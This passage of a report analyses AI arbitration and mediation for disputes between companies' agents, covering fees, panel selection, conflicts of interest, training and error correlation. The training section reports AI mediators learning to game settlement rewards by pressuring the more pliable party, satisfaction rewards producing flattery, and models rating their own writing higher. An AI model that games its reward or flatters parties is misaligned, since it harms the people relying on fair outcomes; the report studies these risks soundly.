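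No later count of the AI Arbitrator's cases is public, so it may have issued awards since March. Its caseload is still likely to be tiny beside the American Arbitration Association's other work. The association's *2025 AAA Annual Report* counts almost 12,000 business-to-business cases filed that year, with claims totalling $21.4 billion. That averages about $1.8 million a case, though a few very large claims must raise the average considerably.

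The law firm Quinn Emanuel partly blames the slow start on the rule that both sides must consent, either in the contract or after the dispute begins. Once a dispute has begun, a company that expects to lose has little reason to agree to a faster decision. The Mondaq author could not recall, in over twenty years of practice, a dispute in which both parties wanted to arbitrate. A company that wants this procedure should therefore write it into its contracts. Law360 expects such clauses to cover only two-party disputes below a stated amount, and to let the parties opt in or out when a case is filed.

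Other institutions have gone less far. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) found no express provisions on AI in the arbitration rules of the London, Singapore and International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) arbitration bodies or the United Nations trade law commission. *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority* (Bolado, 2026) reports that the ICC is preparing a protocol that would allow AI tools but keep the decision with the human arbitrator.

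### Faster schemes, mostly on paper

ADRP, the draft protocol by Stone, would let a panel of AI arbitrators decide cases up to $1,000 outright. Larger cases would go to human arbitrators, with an optional legal review. The AI panel would have four hours to decide and the human panel 24 hours. The draft sets no length for the evidence stage that comes before, so a whole case would take longer than that.

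Each party's evidence would also have to fit within the draft's limits of 20 files and 10 megabytes. The 50,000-row dataset would fit only if each row took up less than 200 bytes, about two lines of text, and the file contained nothing else. In practice, the companies would submit a sample and a hash of the full delivery.

A program would draw the arbitrators at random from a list that SwarmSync.AI maintains, using the hash of the claim as the starting point. Anyone could check the draw afterwards, but the filer must not be able to run it beforehand, because it could then keep rewording its claim until it drew a panel it liked. A secret key held by someone else would prevent this, but the draft doesn't specify who would hold it.

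The human panel's pay looks far too low. Arbitrators would share 2% of the transaction's value, which is $100 in the dataset case, or about $33 each for three people who must read the file and rule within a day. Forfeited filing fees may add to this. The same formula could work for an AI panel, since 2% of a $250 order is $5, which may cover the cost of running several models on a short file. Gorer worries that cheap AI procedures will create a two-tier system in which only valuable cases get human attention. ADRP builds in such a split at $1,000. But without an AI panel, a company with a $250 dispute would probably get no arbitration at all.

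Circle's plan for its Arc blockchain network is at an earlier stage. In an interview published on 17 October 2026, Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, described AI jurors or arbitrators working alongside human ones to review contested work before a decision on payment, according to EconoTimes. The plan includes staking, which generally means that participants put down a deposit they can lose. The EconoTimes account gives no launch date and no information on fees or who would choose the jurors.

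Kleros already uses staking to decide real claims, although these are brought by people rather than by companies' agents. Jurors deposit Kleros's own token, and a program draws them at random, with better odds for those who deposit more. Jurors who vote with the majority share the fees and receive part of the minority's deposits. Each appeal goes to a new jury of twice the size plus one, so three jurors become seven and then 15. Each appeal also costs more, because the appealing party must pay for the larger jury.

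A Kleros juror earns money by voting as the others do. When the evidence clearly favours one side, a juror can safely expect the others to choose the correct answer, but that may not be true in the dataset case. A juror who spends an hour on the labelling guide and concludes that the shortfall is trivial will lose money if the others just notice that 93.5 is less than 95. ADRP avoids tokens for a different reason, which is that American regulators might treat them as securities. It puts off token-based panels until lawyers have reviewed them.

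| Scheme | Who decides | Time to rule | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arbitrator | A human, working from an AI draft | Five business days after the parties' comments | Open to users; no award by March 2026 |
| ADRP | AI panel up to $1,000, humans above | Four hours or 24 hours | Draft; a 90-day trial must come first |
| Circle's Arc plan | AI and human jurors | Not announced | Announced only |
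| Kleros | Jurors who deposit tokens | Varies with the type of case | Running, for people's claims |

### What a $5,000 case costs

The association's fee is half the amount in dispute between the dataset companies. The arbitrator may order one side to repay the other's fee, so the buyer's result depends on that decision as well as on the refund. Under ADRP, the buyer would get its $500 filing fee back if it won, forfeit half of it if it lost after bringing new evidence, and forfeit all of it if the claim was frivolous.

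| Result for the buyer, after fees | AI Arbitrator, buyer bears the fee | AI Arbitrator, loser bears the fee | ADRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid at filing | $2,500 | $2,500 | $500 |
| Full refund | $5,000 − $2,500 = $2,500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Half refund | $0 | $0 to $2,500, as the arbitrator decides | $2,250 |
| No refund | −$2,500 | −$2,500 | −$250, or −$500 if frivolous |
| Average, with a 65% chance of a full refund and otherwise nothing | $750 | $2,375 | about $3,160 |

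The buyer's cost under ADRP is $250 because the draft refunds only half the fee in a case like the hotel booked in the wrong Portland. The principal there recovered 70% of the price, but the draft counts this as a loss with new evidence. A buyer that expects a partial award should therefore claim a realistic sum, although the draft does not state that a smaller claim would avoid the forfeit. The table also leaves out the arbitrators' $100, which is supposed to come from the losing party's escrow. A losing seller has no escrow because only the buyer put money in.

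The companies must also pay their own staff or lawyers. If that costs the buyer $600 and it also has to pay the association's fee, its total cost is $3,100, and with a 65% chance of winning it gains only $150 on average. The smallest claim worth filing is the total cost divided by the chance of winning, which is $3,100 ÷ 0.65, or about $4,770. For ADRP, the calculation must include the half of the fee that the buyer forfeits if it loses.

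| Buyer's chance of winning | Smallest claim worth filing, AI Arbitrator | Smallest claim worth filing, ADRP |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $6,200 | about $1,260 |
| 65% | about $4,770 | about $950 |
| 80% | about $3,880 | about $760 |

If an agent prepared the claim for $20 instead of $600, the ADRP figure at 65% would fall to about $32, but the AI Arbitrator's would still be almost $3,900. The AI Arbitrator's flat $2,500 fee falls to ADRP's rate of 10% only when the claim reaches $25,000, which was the upper limit for the AI Arbitrator's construction cases in May. A buyer with several complaints against the same seller can spread the fee across them, because the rules set a single fee for a claimant's "claim(s)". Ten disputed deliveries of $5,000 in one case would cost $250 each in fees, if the claims are similar enough to decide together.

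The arbitration fee also affects settlement talks, even if nobody ends up paying it. Suppose a buyer claims $5,000, each company would spend $300 on its own preparation, and the filer would pay the $2,500 fee. If the buyer puts its chance of winning at 65%, it should accept anything above $450. If the seller puts the buyer's chance at 55%, it should pay up to $3,050. Any settlement between those amounts is better for both than arbitration, but a seller who knows the buyer's position can offer $500 and expect the buyer to be tempted. If the money stays in escrow after a complaint and the seller must file to get paid, the fee weakens the seller's position instead. The contract should say who files and require each company to pay half the fee at the start, so that neither gains from waiting for the other to file.

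Under ADRP, the refund rules for withdrawn claims have a similar effect. A buyer who settles before the evidence stage gets back $375 of its $500 fee, and one who settles after it opens gets back $125. A buyer with a 60% chance of winning would recover $400 of the fee on average if it continued to a ruling, so once the evidence stage has opened, it will want $275 more from the seller to give up the claim. The companies will often learn the most from seeing each other's evidence, so the draft makes settling harder just when it should become easier.

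Cheap filing could let buyers profit from hopeless claims. Under ADRP, such a claim on a $500 order would cost the buyer at most $50, while the seller might spend much more defending itself and would then rather settle. Stone suggests limiting each principal's disputes to 0.5% of its transactions over the past 30 days, so a company with 1,000 transactions a month could file five. Taken literally, the limit would stop a company with fewer than 200 transactions a month from filing at all, so it needs to allow every company at least one or two disputes.

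### One arbitrator or several

A panel makes fewer mistakes than one arbitrator if its members judge independently. If each arbitrator is right 80% of the time, a majority of three would be right in 89.6% of cases and a majority of five in 94.2%. In the dataset dispute, where one side gets the full $5,000, using three arbitrators instead of one would keep an average of $480 from going to the wrong company, but two more human arbitrators would cost more than that. Going from three to five would save only another $230.

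Extra AI arbitrators cost almost nothing, which is why ADRP can use panels for small claims. But the calculation fails if the members tend to make the same mistake, as copies of one model probably will. Stone recommends mixing operators, jurisdictions and model providers, and monitoring whether particular pairs of arbitrators keep voting together. The draft describes the original panel as "3 of 5" in one place and as three arbitrators in another, so it is unclear whether three of five members must agree or only three sit.

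The dataset companies should choose a single human arbitrator. If they had 10 claims a month, each under $1,000, a panel of different AI models would make more sense, as long as a person checked a sample of its rulings.

### Free choice or final offers

An arbitrator can usually award any sum the contract allows. The association's form also lets a claimant ask for some "other type of resolution", so the buyer could ask an arbitrator to order relabelling, which ADRP cannot order.

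Letting the arbitrator choose any award can undermine the earlier negotiation. If the companies expect the arbitrator to split the difference, they gain by exaggerating, as with Cognizant's pricing program. The buyer will claim the whole $5,000, the seller will offer nothing, and both will avoid concessions that might become the new starting point.

Final-offer arbitration removes that incentive. Each side submits one figure, and the arbitrator must choose the one closer to what seems fair rather than a number in between. The economist Carl Stevens proposed the method for labour disputes in 1966, and Major League Baseball has used it to settle players' salaries since 1974.

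Suppose both companies expect the arbitrator to consider a refund of about $2,000 fair, with a standard deviation of $400. The seller offers $1,500. If the buyer asks for $2,500, the midpoint is $2,000, so the buyer wins half the time and gets $2,000 on average. If the buyer asks for $5,000, the midpoint is $3,250, and the buyer wins only if the arbitrator thinks more than $3,250 is fair. That happens about once in a thousand cases, so the buyer gets hardly more than $1,500 on average.

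Each side must weigh a better figure against a smaller chance of winning. A buyer who raises its demand by a dollar gets that dollar only when it wins, and moves the midpoint 50 cents against itself. The two effects balance for both sides when the midpoint is the figure the arbitrator is equally likely to go above or below, and when the gap between the offers is

gap = 1 ÷ f(m)

where m is that midpoint and f(m) is the height of the probability curve for the arbitrator's view of a fair refund at that point. For a bell-shaped curve, the gap comes to about 2.5 standard deviations, a result that Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill published in 1983. Here it is about $1,000, which gives the offers of $1,500 and $2,500. The companies don't meet in the middle, but they end up $1,000 apart instead of $5,000, and paying an arbitrator $2,500 to choose between those two figures would be absurd. They would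 do better to agree on $2,000.

The gap between the offers shrinks when the arbitrator is more predictable. With a standard deviation of $100, they would be only about $250 apart. An AI arbitrator that both sides can try out beforehand might be this predictable, and could then have little left to decide.

Final offers have two drawbacks for companies that use agents. The result is slightly riskier, because the refund is either $1,500 or $2,500, which gives a standard deviation of $500, compared with $400 for a free award. A careless offer is also expensive. Suppose the seller offers nothing, the buyer asks for $2,500 and the arbitrator thinks $1,200 is fair. The seller's figure is closer, so the buyer gets nothing. An agent that habitually opens high could easily lose a good claim this way, so a person should approve the offer.

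The companies can add this method to an ordinary arbitration without the arbitrator's help. Each seals its offer before the case begins, and they agree to pay whichever offer is closer to the award. The arbitrator then awards whatever seems fair without seeing either offer. The companies can also limit the risk by agreeing that the refund will be between $1,000 and $3,500, whatever the award.

### Reasons and appeals

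American commercial arbitrators often give no reasons unless the parties ask for them, which saves time and leaves less to argue about afterwards. Reasons are more useful when the companies will trade again. If the arbitrator explains that "95% accuracy" means a match with one reference answer, the companies can apply that definition to their next ten orders. An award of $2,000 without reasons would not settle what the term means.

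The AI Arbitrator gives brief reasons, and the association keeps the award confidential. Stone wants the reasons to be useful to other companies as well. ADRP would index every ruling by the type of order and the claim, and later arbitrators would have to follow earlier rulings on similar orders or explain why they differ. A few early mistakes could then spread through many cases, especially if the first rulings came from small claims that the parties had not argued thoroughly. The first version of the system would store the rulings but have no search tool, so arbitrators would have trouble finding the ones they must cite.

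ADRP allows one appeal to five new arbitrators, at least four of whom must take part. The loser has 48 hours to file in a dataset-sized case and 12 hours in a smaller one. The fee is one and a half times the original, or $750 here. If the forfeit rules work the same way on appeal, a buyer who had lost everything would risk $375 for a chance of $5,000. Leaving out the buyer's own costs, an appeal would be worthwhile if its chance of winning was above 7%. Most losers think their chances are better than that, so the companies should expect an appeal in nearly every case where one side loses outright, and include it in their estimates of cost and time.

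The AI Arbitrator's rules provide no appeal on the merits, and a court can set an award aside only on narrow grounds. For a $5,000 dispute, having no appeal seems the better choice, because a second round would probably cost more than the errors it corrected. An appeal makes more sense when the same ruling will govern hundreds of orders. The contract can limit appeals to disputes above a set amount, with all claims that share a cause added together to reach it.

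### When a deadline passes

The two procedures also differ in what happens when someone misses a deadline. If the seller in an AI Arbitrator case sends nothing, the case goes ahead on the buyer's documents, and the arbitrator still has to decide whether the buyer has proved its claim. If the buyer misses the deadline for its own main submission and there is no counterclaim, the association closes the case and keeps the fee. If the award is late, the money stays where it is.

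When arbitrators rule late, one ADRP default appoints a new panel and another, conflicting default refunds the buyer. How much this conflict matters depends on how often panels are late. The draft treats up to 5% of late rulings in the trial as tolerable. If a late ruling refunds both the price and the buyer's fee, a buyer that knowingly files a hopeless claim on a $5,000 order has, at that 5% rate, a 5% chance of gaining $5,000 and a 95% chance of losing its $500 fee. That is an average gain of $250 against an average loss of $475. The claim is worth filing only if panels are late more than about 9% of the time.

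However, the filing fee stops rising at $1,000, which makes hopeless claims more tempting on larger orders. If 5% of rulings are late, such a claim is profitable on average for any order above $19,000. On a $50,000 order, it would gain $2,500 on average and cost $950. A buyer that could also deliberately delay the panel would gain much more. Companies that adopt the draft should therefore write the hold-and-reassign option into both mandates and name the person who appoints the new panel.

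## Choosing and training the mediator or arbitrator

Whoever appoints a new panel after a missed deadline can influence the ruling without changing the evidence. In the dataset dispute, an arbitrator who reads "95% accuracy" strictly will order a full refund, while one who allows for measurement error may order a small price cut. Both would be ruling in good faith, so the choice of arbitrator may matter more than anything the companies argue afterwards.

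### Five ways to pick

| Method | Who can tilt it | How that would show |
|---|---|---|
| Joint choice | The side that knows more about the candidates | The same name recurs in one company's cases |
| Strike list | Whoever writes the list, or the side that knows more about the names | One side's strikes track past rulings closely and the other's look random |
| Appointment by an institution | The institution, if it wants to keep frequent customers | A few neutrals get most of the cases, and frequent customers do unusually well before them |
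| Pool named in the contract | The company that drafted the contract, or the operator that runs the pool | Neutrals disappear from the pool after ruling against the operator's customers |
| Verifiable random draw | Whoever controls the pool, or anyone who can repeat the draw | One operator supplies much of the pool, or filers withdraw claims and refile them with small changes |

The simplest method is for both sides to choose the neutral together, and the loser will find it hard to complain about someone it accepted. This works best before a dispute, because once one begins, each side tends to distrust any name the other suggests. The dataset contract could name one arbitrator and two substitutes.

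With a strike list, an institution sends both companies the same names, and each crosses out those it objects to. Suppose the list has five arbitrators, ranging from the most generous to buyers to the most generous to sellers, and each side strikes two. If both know the arbitrators' records, their strikes remove the two at each end, and the middle one decides the case. If only the seller knows the records, it strikes the two who favour buyers, and the buyer strikes two of the other three at random. The remaining arbitrator will be friendlier to sellers than the middle one two times out of three.

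The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found a similar imbalance in disputes between American investors and their brokers, where both sides strike names from a randomly generated list of arbitrators. They estimated that choosing arbitrators without either side's input would raise the average award to investors by about $60,000. Around 40% of that difference arises because arbitrators earn fees only if the parties choose them, so the whole pool gradually comes to favour the better-informed side.

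Suppliers of AI neutrals would face the same pressure. A company with many disputes could also run hundreds of invented cases through every model on the list before striking any, while its opponent in a single $5,000 dispute would not bother. An institution can reduce this advantage by giving both sides the same past rulings and the same number of trial cases.

If the contract names a pool of mediators or arbitrators, the pool's operator may be able to change its members later. The companies should record a hash of the membership list when they sign, so that nobody can replace members without being noticed after a delivery goes wrong.

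ADRP, Stone's draft protocol, draws arbitrators at random from a pool. Anyone can check the draw, but this check does not cover the makeup of the pool. If one operator secretly controlled 40% of a large pool, a fair draw of three arbitrators would give it a majority in 35% of cases. With 20% of the pool it would have a majority in 10% of cases, and with 10% in about 3%. Stone lists capture of the pool by one operator among the draft's remaining risks and hopes that a later, decentralised version will reduce it. A cap on each operator's share would help sooner, if the pool also had to publish who owns each arbitrator and which model it runs on.

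The companies can stop a filer from rewording its claim until it draws a panel it likes. When they sign the contract, each sends the other the hash of a secret random number. After one of them files a claim, both reveal their numbers, and the program draws the panel using both numbers and the claim. Neither side can predict the result from its own number. If one refuses to reveal its number, an institution appoints the arbitrators.

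### When the neutral has an interest in the result

Human arbitrators disclose family ties, shareholdings and past work for a party. Under the International Bar Association's guidelines, an arbitrator should also disclose two or more appointments by the same party within three years. AI neutrals create conflicts of interest that such rules were not written to address.

The neutral may run on the same model as one party's agent. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, while random picks among the three wrong answers would match about a third of the time. Two copies of one model would probably agree on mistakes even more often. So if the buyer's agent misreads a clause, a neutral on the same model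 is likely to misread it the same way and rule against a seller who read it correctly. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 could often recognise their own writing and tended to rate it above other texts. That could help a party whose agent wrote its arguments with the neutral's model.

Each party should therefore state which model and version drafted its contract terms and its arguments, and the neutral's operator should state which model and version the neutral uses. A company that wants to keep this private can tell only the institution, which then checks for a match. If there is one, the other side should be able to demand a different neutral without giving further reasons.

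The maker of an AI neutral's model may be a party to the dispute or a supplier to one. A neutral built on OpenAI's model would have an obvious conflict in a dispute between OpenAI and Hugging Face, but other links are harder to see. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so a neutral running on Claude would have a conflict in a dispute over an Amazon service. The companies that build the neutral can also have conflicts. The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) say the association developed its AI Arbitrator with QuantumBlack, part of the consulting firm McKinsey, whose clients could easily include a party.

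Only a few companies make leading AI models, so a rule against any business link between them and the parties would exclude almost every AI neutral. A more practical rule would require the operator to disclose the model's maker, the maker's large investors and the firms that built the system, and each party to disclose any ownership link or large contract with them. An ordinary subscription to the model need not count. An ownership link should disqualify the neutral, and the other side should decide whether a large contract does.

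The third conflict arises because an operator earns more from a company that files 500 claims a year than from one that files a single claim. The best evidence on this concerns human arbitrators. Alexander Colvin and Mark Gough studied thousands of employment cases administered by the American Arbitration Association. Employees won 17.9% of cases when the employer was appearing before the arbitrator for the first time, and 4.5% after the employer had appeared before the same arbitrator 25 times. Arbitrators may favour the customers who bring them work. But employers that arbitrate often also tend to have better lawyers and may settle the claims they expect to lose, so the gap doesn't prove favouritism.

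In 2009 Minnesota's attorney general sued an arbitration institution, the National Arbitration Forum, alleging that it secretly had financial ties to the debt collectors who brought many of its cases. Within days the forum agreed to stop handling consumer disputes.

An AI neutral earns no fee and usually keeps no memory of a party's earlier cases, so any favouritism would have to come from the operator, which picks the model, writes its instructions and decides when to change them. A party that files often would still learn which arguments work, because it has seen hundreds of rulings by the same system.

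Taken literally, ADRP's payment rule also gives arbitrators a financial incentive to favour the seller. Their pay comes from the losing party's escrow, and only the buyer has money there. In the dataset case, the arbitrators would collect their $100 if the seller won and have no clear source of pay if the buyer won. Both sides should pay the fees in advance, whatever the result.

The operator should publish how many cases each frequent filer has had, the results, the fees the filer paid and which neutrals decided the cases. California already requires arbitration providers to publish similar data on consumer cases, and researchers have used it to study employment arbitration. A seller facing its first claim could then see, for example, that the buyer had won 48 of its last 50 cases, and could ask why.

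### What the training rewards

Developers can train an AI neutral to imitate past decisions or to score well on some measure of a good result. Either way, it may learn something nobody intended.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR) took the first route. It trained its AI Arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards, refined it with examples that experts had labelled, and compares its draft awards with expert human judgement. Construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback during testing. The system learns realistic reasoning from the awards, but it also learns the arbitrators' habits. If arbitrators often split the difference when evidence was thin, the system will probably do the same. If they favoured frequent customers, it could learn that too. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's assessment of the tool, repeats the association's statement that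 it has detected and corrected biases, but does not name the biases or the corrections.

Past awards also leave out the disputes that companies settled and most of the evidence that the arbitrators saw. A model trained on them may become better at justifying a result than at working out what happened. The association now accepts commercial cases, but a model would learn little from construction awards about disputes like the dataset one, which involves rows with two defensible labels.

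AI mediators have no arbitral awards to imitate, so developers often train them by rewarding results. The clearest example is the mediator that Wei and colleagues tested on simulated Chinese disputes. Its planning model first imitated the mediators in published cases, then went through 1,000 simulated mediations of reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that score higher. After each of the mediator's turns, another language model judged several times whether the dispute had got worse, stayed the same, improved or been resolved. The researchers converted its answers to numbers and used the average as the reward.

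The share of disputes settled rose from 76.9% after imitation alone to 90.7% after reinforcement learning, which rewarded the mediator for settlements. The reward did not directly measure how far the parties' attitudes had moved, and a separate measure of this rose by only about 2%.

Rewarding settlements also teaches a mediator to push whichever side gives way more easily. Suppose the dataset buyer asks for $3,300, the seller offers $2,700, and an even compromise would be $3,000. Each message from the mediator moves the seller's agent by $100 but the buyer's agent by only $20. Reaching $3,000 takes 18 messages, three to the seller and 15 to the buyer, while pushing only the seller takes six and ends at $3,300. If the reward counts settlements, or favours quick ones, the mediator will learn to push only the seller. The seller would still do slightly better than in arbitration, since its limit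 was $3,350, but the buyer would get $650 of the $700 that the two sides gain by settling.

The effect is worse when no good settlement exists. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) describes language models trained to bargain, not to mediate. Their final answer is scored from zero to five, and they score zero if they reach no agreement within the turn limit. A mediator trained this way would score zero if the parties left without settling. Before the re-scored sample, the dataset buyer wanted at least $3,400 and the seller would pay at most $3,100. Such a mediator would have a reason to talk them into $3,250, leaving each $150 worse off than it expected to be after arbitration.

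Research on software that plays games offers better targets. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents can hand their moves to a mediator for a fixed number of steps, and the mediator's reward is the sum of those agents' rewards. Applied to the dataset, this would encourage the mediator to find the relabelling deal, which makes the total larger. But the reward would be the same for a refund of $2,700 as for one of $3,300, because moving money from one company to the other leaves the total unchanged. The mediator in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) decides which agent leads, and is trained to make the agents' expected returns fair. One way to build fairness into a refund is to maximise the product of the two sides' gains, as Cognizant's pricing program does. At $3,000 each company gains $350 and the product is 122,500,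 while at $3,300 the gains are $650 and $50 and the product is 32,500.

Either target requires knowing each side's true limit. These limits are known in a simulation, so a developer can use them in training and give a negative score to any deal that leaves a party worse off than it would be in arbitration. It is an open question whether what the model learns would carry over to real companies, which exaggerate their limits.

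Rewarding a mediator for the parties' satisfaction can teach it to flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, and partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A flattering mediator does harm because each side comes away more convinced that it is right. In Bergen and Kraus's study, people attached slightly more importance to their demands after talking to an AI that kept affirming them.

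Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, used participants' feedback more cautiously. They recorded 432 conversations in which an AI facilitator helped three people discuss a policy, divide real money or agree on a charity. A language model turned the transcripts, results and participants' ratings into a written playbook, and an AI judge compared each new version with the previous one. The judge's preferences had matched those of human annotators fairly well (kappa 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The underlying model never changed, so this was not reinforcement learning.

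A facilitator following the final playbook of 53 rules ran 462 live conversations with new participants. It spoke 25% fewer times than the earlier facilitator, which had hand-written instructions, and participants reported less friction and more comfort in speaking. The researchers compared the new groups with groups from the earlier stage, so some of the difference could come from who took part. None of the tasks was a dispute over a past loss. The method is still attractive to companies choosing a mediator because they can read the 53 rules before accepting the mediator and strike out any that tell it to praise people, which they can't do with a model's internal numbers.

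Rewarding a model for agreeing with experts avoids teaching it to flatter, provided the experts agree with each other. Suppose two experts reach the same result in 80% of cases that have two possible outcomes. If they share one underlying view and stray from it at random, each expresses that view about 89% of the time. A model that always gave the shared view would therefore match either expert in only 89% of cases, and one that matched an expert 95% of the time would have learned that expert's quirks. In Wei's study, eight experienced mediators agreed with each other 87% of the time even on whether a mediation had succeeded.

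Many projects do not measure how often their expert reviewers agree. Three specialists reviewed the Colombian law questions, but most subjects had only one reviewer, and Manrique and colleagues acknowledge that no two reviewers assessed questions independently to measure agreement. One question with the answer option "thirty percent (10%)" passed every stage of review, and the scoring counted 14 of the 15 models wrong on it. For disputes like the dataset one, developers should have several arbitrators decide each training case separately and keep all the answers. If two order a full refund and three order a small price cut, the model should learn that the case is uncertain.

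### Why a panel needs different models

If three arbitrators are each right 80% of the time, their majority decision is right 89.6% of the time only if their errors are independent. If all three always fail on the same cases, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. A panel can even be right less often than a single arbitrator. If each arbitrator gets 20 cases in 100 wrong, and exactly one colleague shares each error, the 60 errors fall on 30 cases and the majority is right only 70% of the time.

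Researchers use the error correlation to measure how much judges' errors overlap. It is 0 when judges err independently and 1 when they err on exactly the same cases. The newest figures come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which models judged which of two AI answers was better. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine older models from seven families read pairs of sentences and judged how one related to the other, for example whether it contradicted the other. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the models' forecasts of future events.

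| Study | Judges | Error correlation | Majority's accuracy | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, first set | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 93.3% | Average judge: 92% |
| Hossain and colleagues, harder set | The same three | 0.60 | 68.0% | Average judge: 71% |
| Kohli, one of three main sets | Nine models | 0.39 | 72.0% | Best judge: 71.8% |
| Manrique and colleagues | 15 models | Not calculated | 84.3% | Best model: 90.5% |
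| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 0.77 | None taken | Human forecasters: typically 0.1 to 0.3 |

Had Hossain's three judges erred independently, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time on the first set and 80% on the harder one. A formula from survey statistics turns the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain's three judges are worth 3 ÷ 2.12, or 1.4 independent ones, and Kohli's nine are worth 2.2. With a correlation of 0.39, a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.6. Hossain and colleagues caution that the figure measures lost information and does not predict how often the majority will be right.

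The 15-model vote was much better than the average model, which scored about 75%. A panel is therefore a safer choice for a company that can't tell which model is best. If the company does know, Kohli's results suggest using that model alone. The best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points on the other two main sets. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the loss from shared errors.

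None of these tasks is an arbitration. The legal questions come closest, but each had one right answer and the models could not look anything up. In real cases with long files, the models could make more varied mistakes, or all make the same mistake if a document misleads them.

The evidence is mixed on whether using different suppliers solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered more than 300 models on one leaderboard, found that models from the same developer, of similar size or with the same base design were more likely to agree when both were wrong. It also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. Among the strongest models, the supplier appears to matter much less. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between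 Google's Gemini models. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet's. Giving a neutral a different brand of model from a party's agent therefore only partly removes that conflict.

Mixing strong and weaker models adds more independence. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller, openly available one was only 0.07. Hossain's mixed panel of 11 scored 71.3% on the harder set, compared with 68.0% for the three leading models. On the easier set it scored 91.5%, compared with their 93.3%. Cases that negotiation and mediation fail to settle are probably closer to the harder set, so a mixed panel looks like the better choice for small claims. The companies should first try it on old disputes whose results they trust to be correct, because a weak model can also add errors.

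Unanimous rulings are also less reliable than they look. In Kohli's test, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on about 9% of those. A company that sends only split rulings to a person for review would miss these mistakes. Stone recommends regularly checking a random sample of rulings against an independent panel, and the sample should include unanimous ones. A panel of similar models could easily repeat the errors, so at least some of the checkers should be people.

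### A registry with a fairness score

The Agentic Dispute Protocol, the lapsed draft by Kotecha, proposes that each dispute service publish a list of its neutrals at a fixed place on its website. Every entry would have to give the neutral's identity, whether it is human or AI, its qualifications, its availability and its public key, which lets anyone check its signatures. The draft recommends a bias audit but does not require one.

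The draft illustrates this with two invented neutrals. One is a retired judge with 342 completed cases and a "fairness score" of 0.94. The other is a GPT-4 arbitrator with 15,420 cases, a score of 0.91, and bias figures of 0.02 for gender, 0.03 for the size of the organisation and 0.01 for the size of the claim. The draft gives no formula for any of these. Subtracting the three bias figures from 1 gives 0.94, not 0.91, so the score must measure something else or combine them differently.

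Suppose the 0.03 means that large organisations win three percentage points more often than small ones. An auditor would need about 4,400 cases of each kind to detect that gap reliably. The invented judge's 342 cases, split evenly, would leave a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the dataset companies could learn nothing about her from a three-point gap.

A real gap in win rates between large and small companies might still be fair. If 60% of large companies' claims are valid and 40% of small companies' claims are, a neutral that decides every case correctly will produce a gap of 20 points. To close it, the neutral would have to decide some cases wrongly, for example by rejecting 10 valid claims in every 100 from large companies and accepting 10 invalid ones in every 100 from small companies. A score that rewards equal win rates would rank a neutral that made these errors above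 one that made none.

A more useful score would be the share of test cases in which the ruling stays the same after the tester swaps the parties' names and sizes. A score of 0.91 would then mean that nine rulings in 100 depended on who the parties were. The registry would also have to publish which companies those nine rulings favoured, since nine that all favour the larger company are worse than nine split between larger and smaller ones. A neutral that always ruled for the buyer would score 1.00, so the companies would also need to know its accuracy on the same cases.

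The score also depends on who calculates it. In Kotecha's example, Consulate, the company that runs the service, publishes both the audit results and the advice on choosing a neutral on its website, so it would be grading the neutrals whose work it sells. An outside auditor should choose the test cases and keep them secret, or suppliers will train their neutrals on them.

An AI neutral's score should also list the exact model, the hash of its instructions and the date of the test. The draft's example gives a model version but not the instructions. An experienced judge will probably decide next month much as she did last month, but an operator can change an AI neutral's behaviour in an afternoon by editing one line of its instructions. The old score should lapse as soon as the instructions change, and cases already under way should stay with the version the parties accepted.

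## Testing whether an AI neutral can be trusted

A company considering an AI neutral needs to know whether it decides correctly, whether it would decide the same case the same way twice, and whether irrelevant details such as the parties' names affect its rulings. The company also needs to know whether the neutral favours text from its own model family, keeps confidential information secret and withstands manipulation. Only the test of correctness needs a known right answer. For most of the others, a tester can change something that shouldn't matter, run the case again and see whether the ruling changes.

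### Does it decide correctly?

The test closest to commercial disputes used real disputes with money at stake. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five language models on 259 disputed markets from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. When a user challenges a proposed result, holders of a token called UMA vote on it. The models received the rules of each market and were told to search the web only for information from before the vote. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final result in 89.6% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0%, while GPT-4o matched it in 78.4%. The margin of error is almost four points either way, so the test can't rank the top three.

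These figures measure agreement with the voters, who can be wrong. One market, with more than $200 million in trades, was on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. The voters decided that this was not a suit, and many traders objected. A model that disagreed with the voters would be marked wrong. Some models may also have read later news, since nothing but their instructions prevented it.

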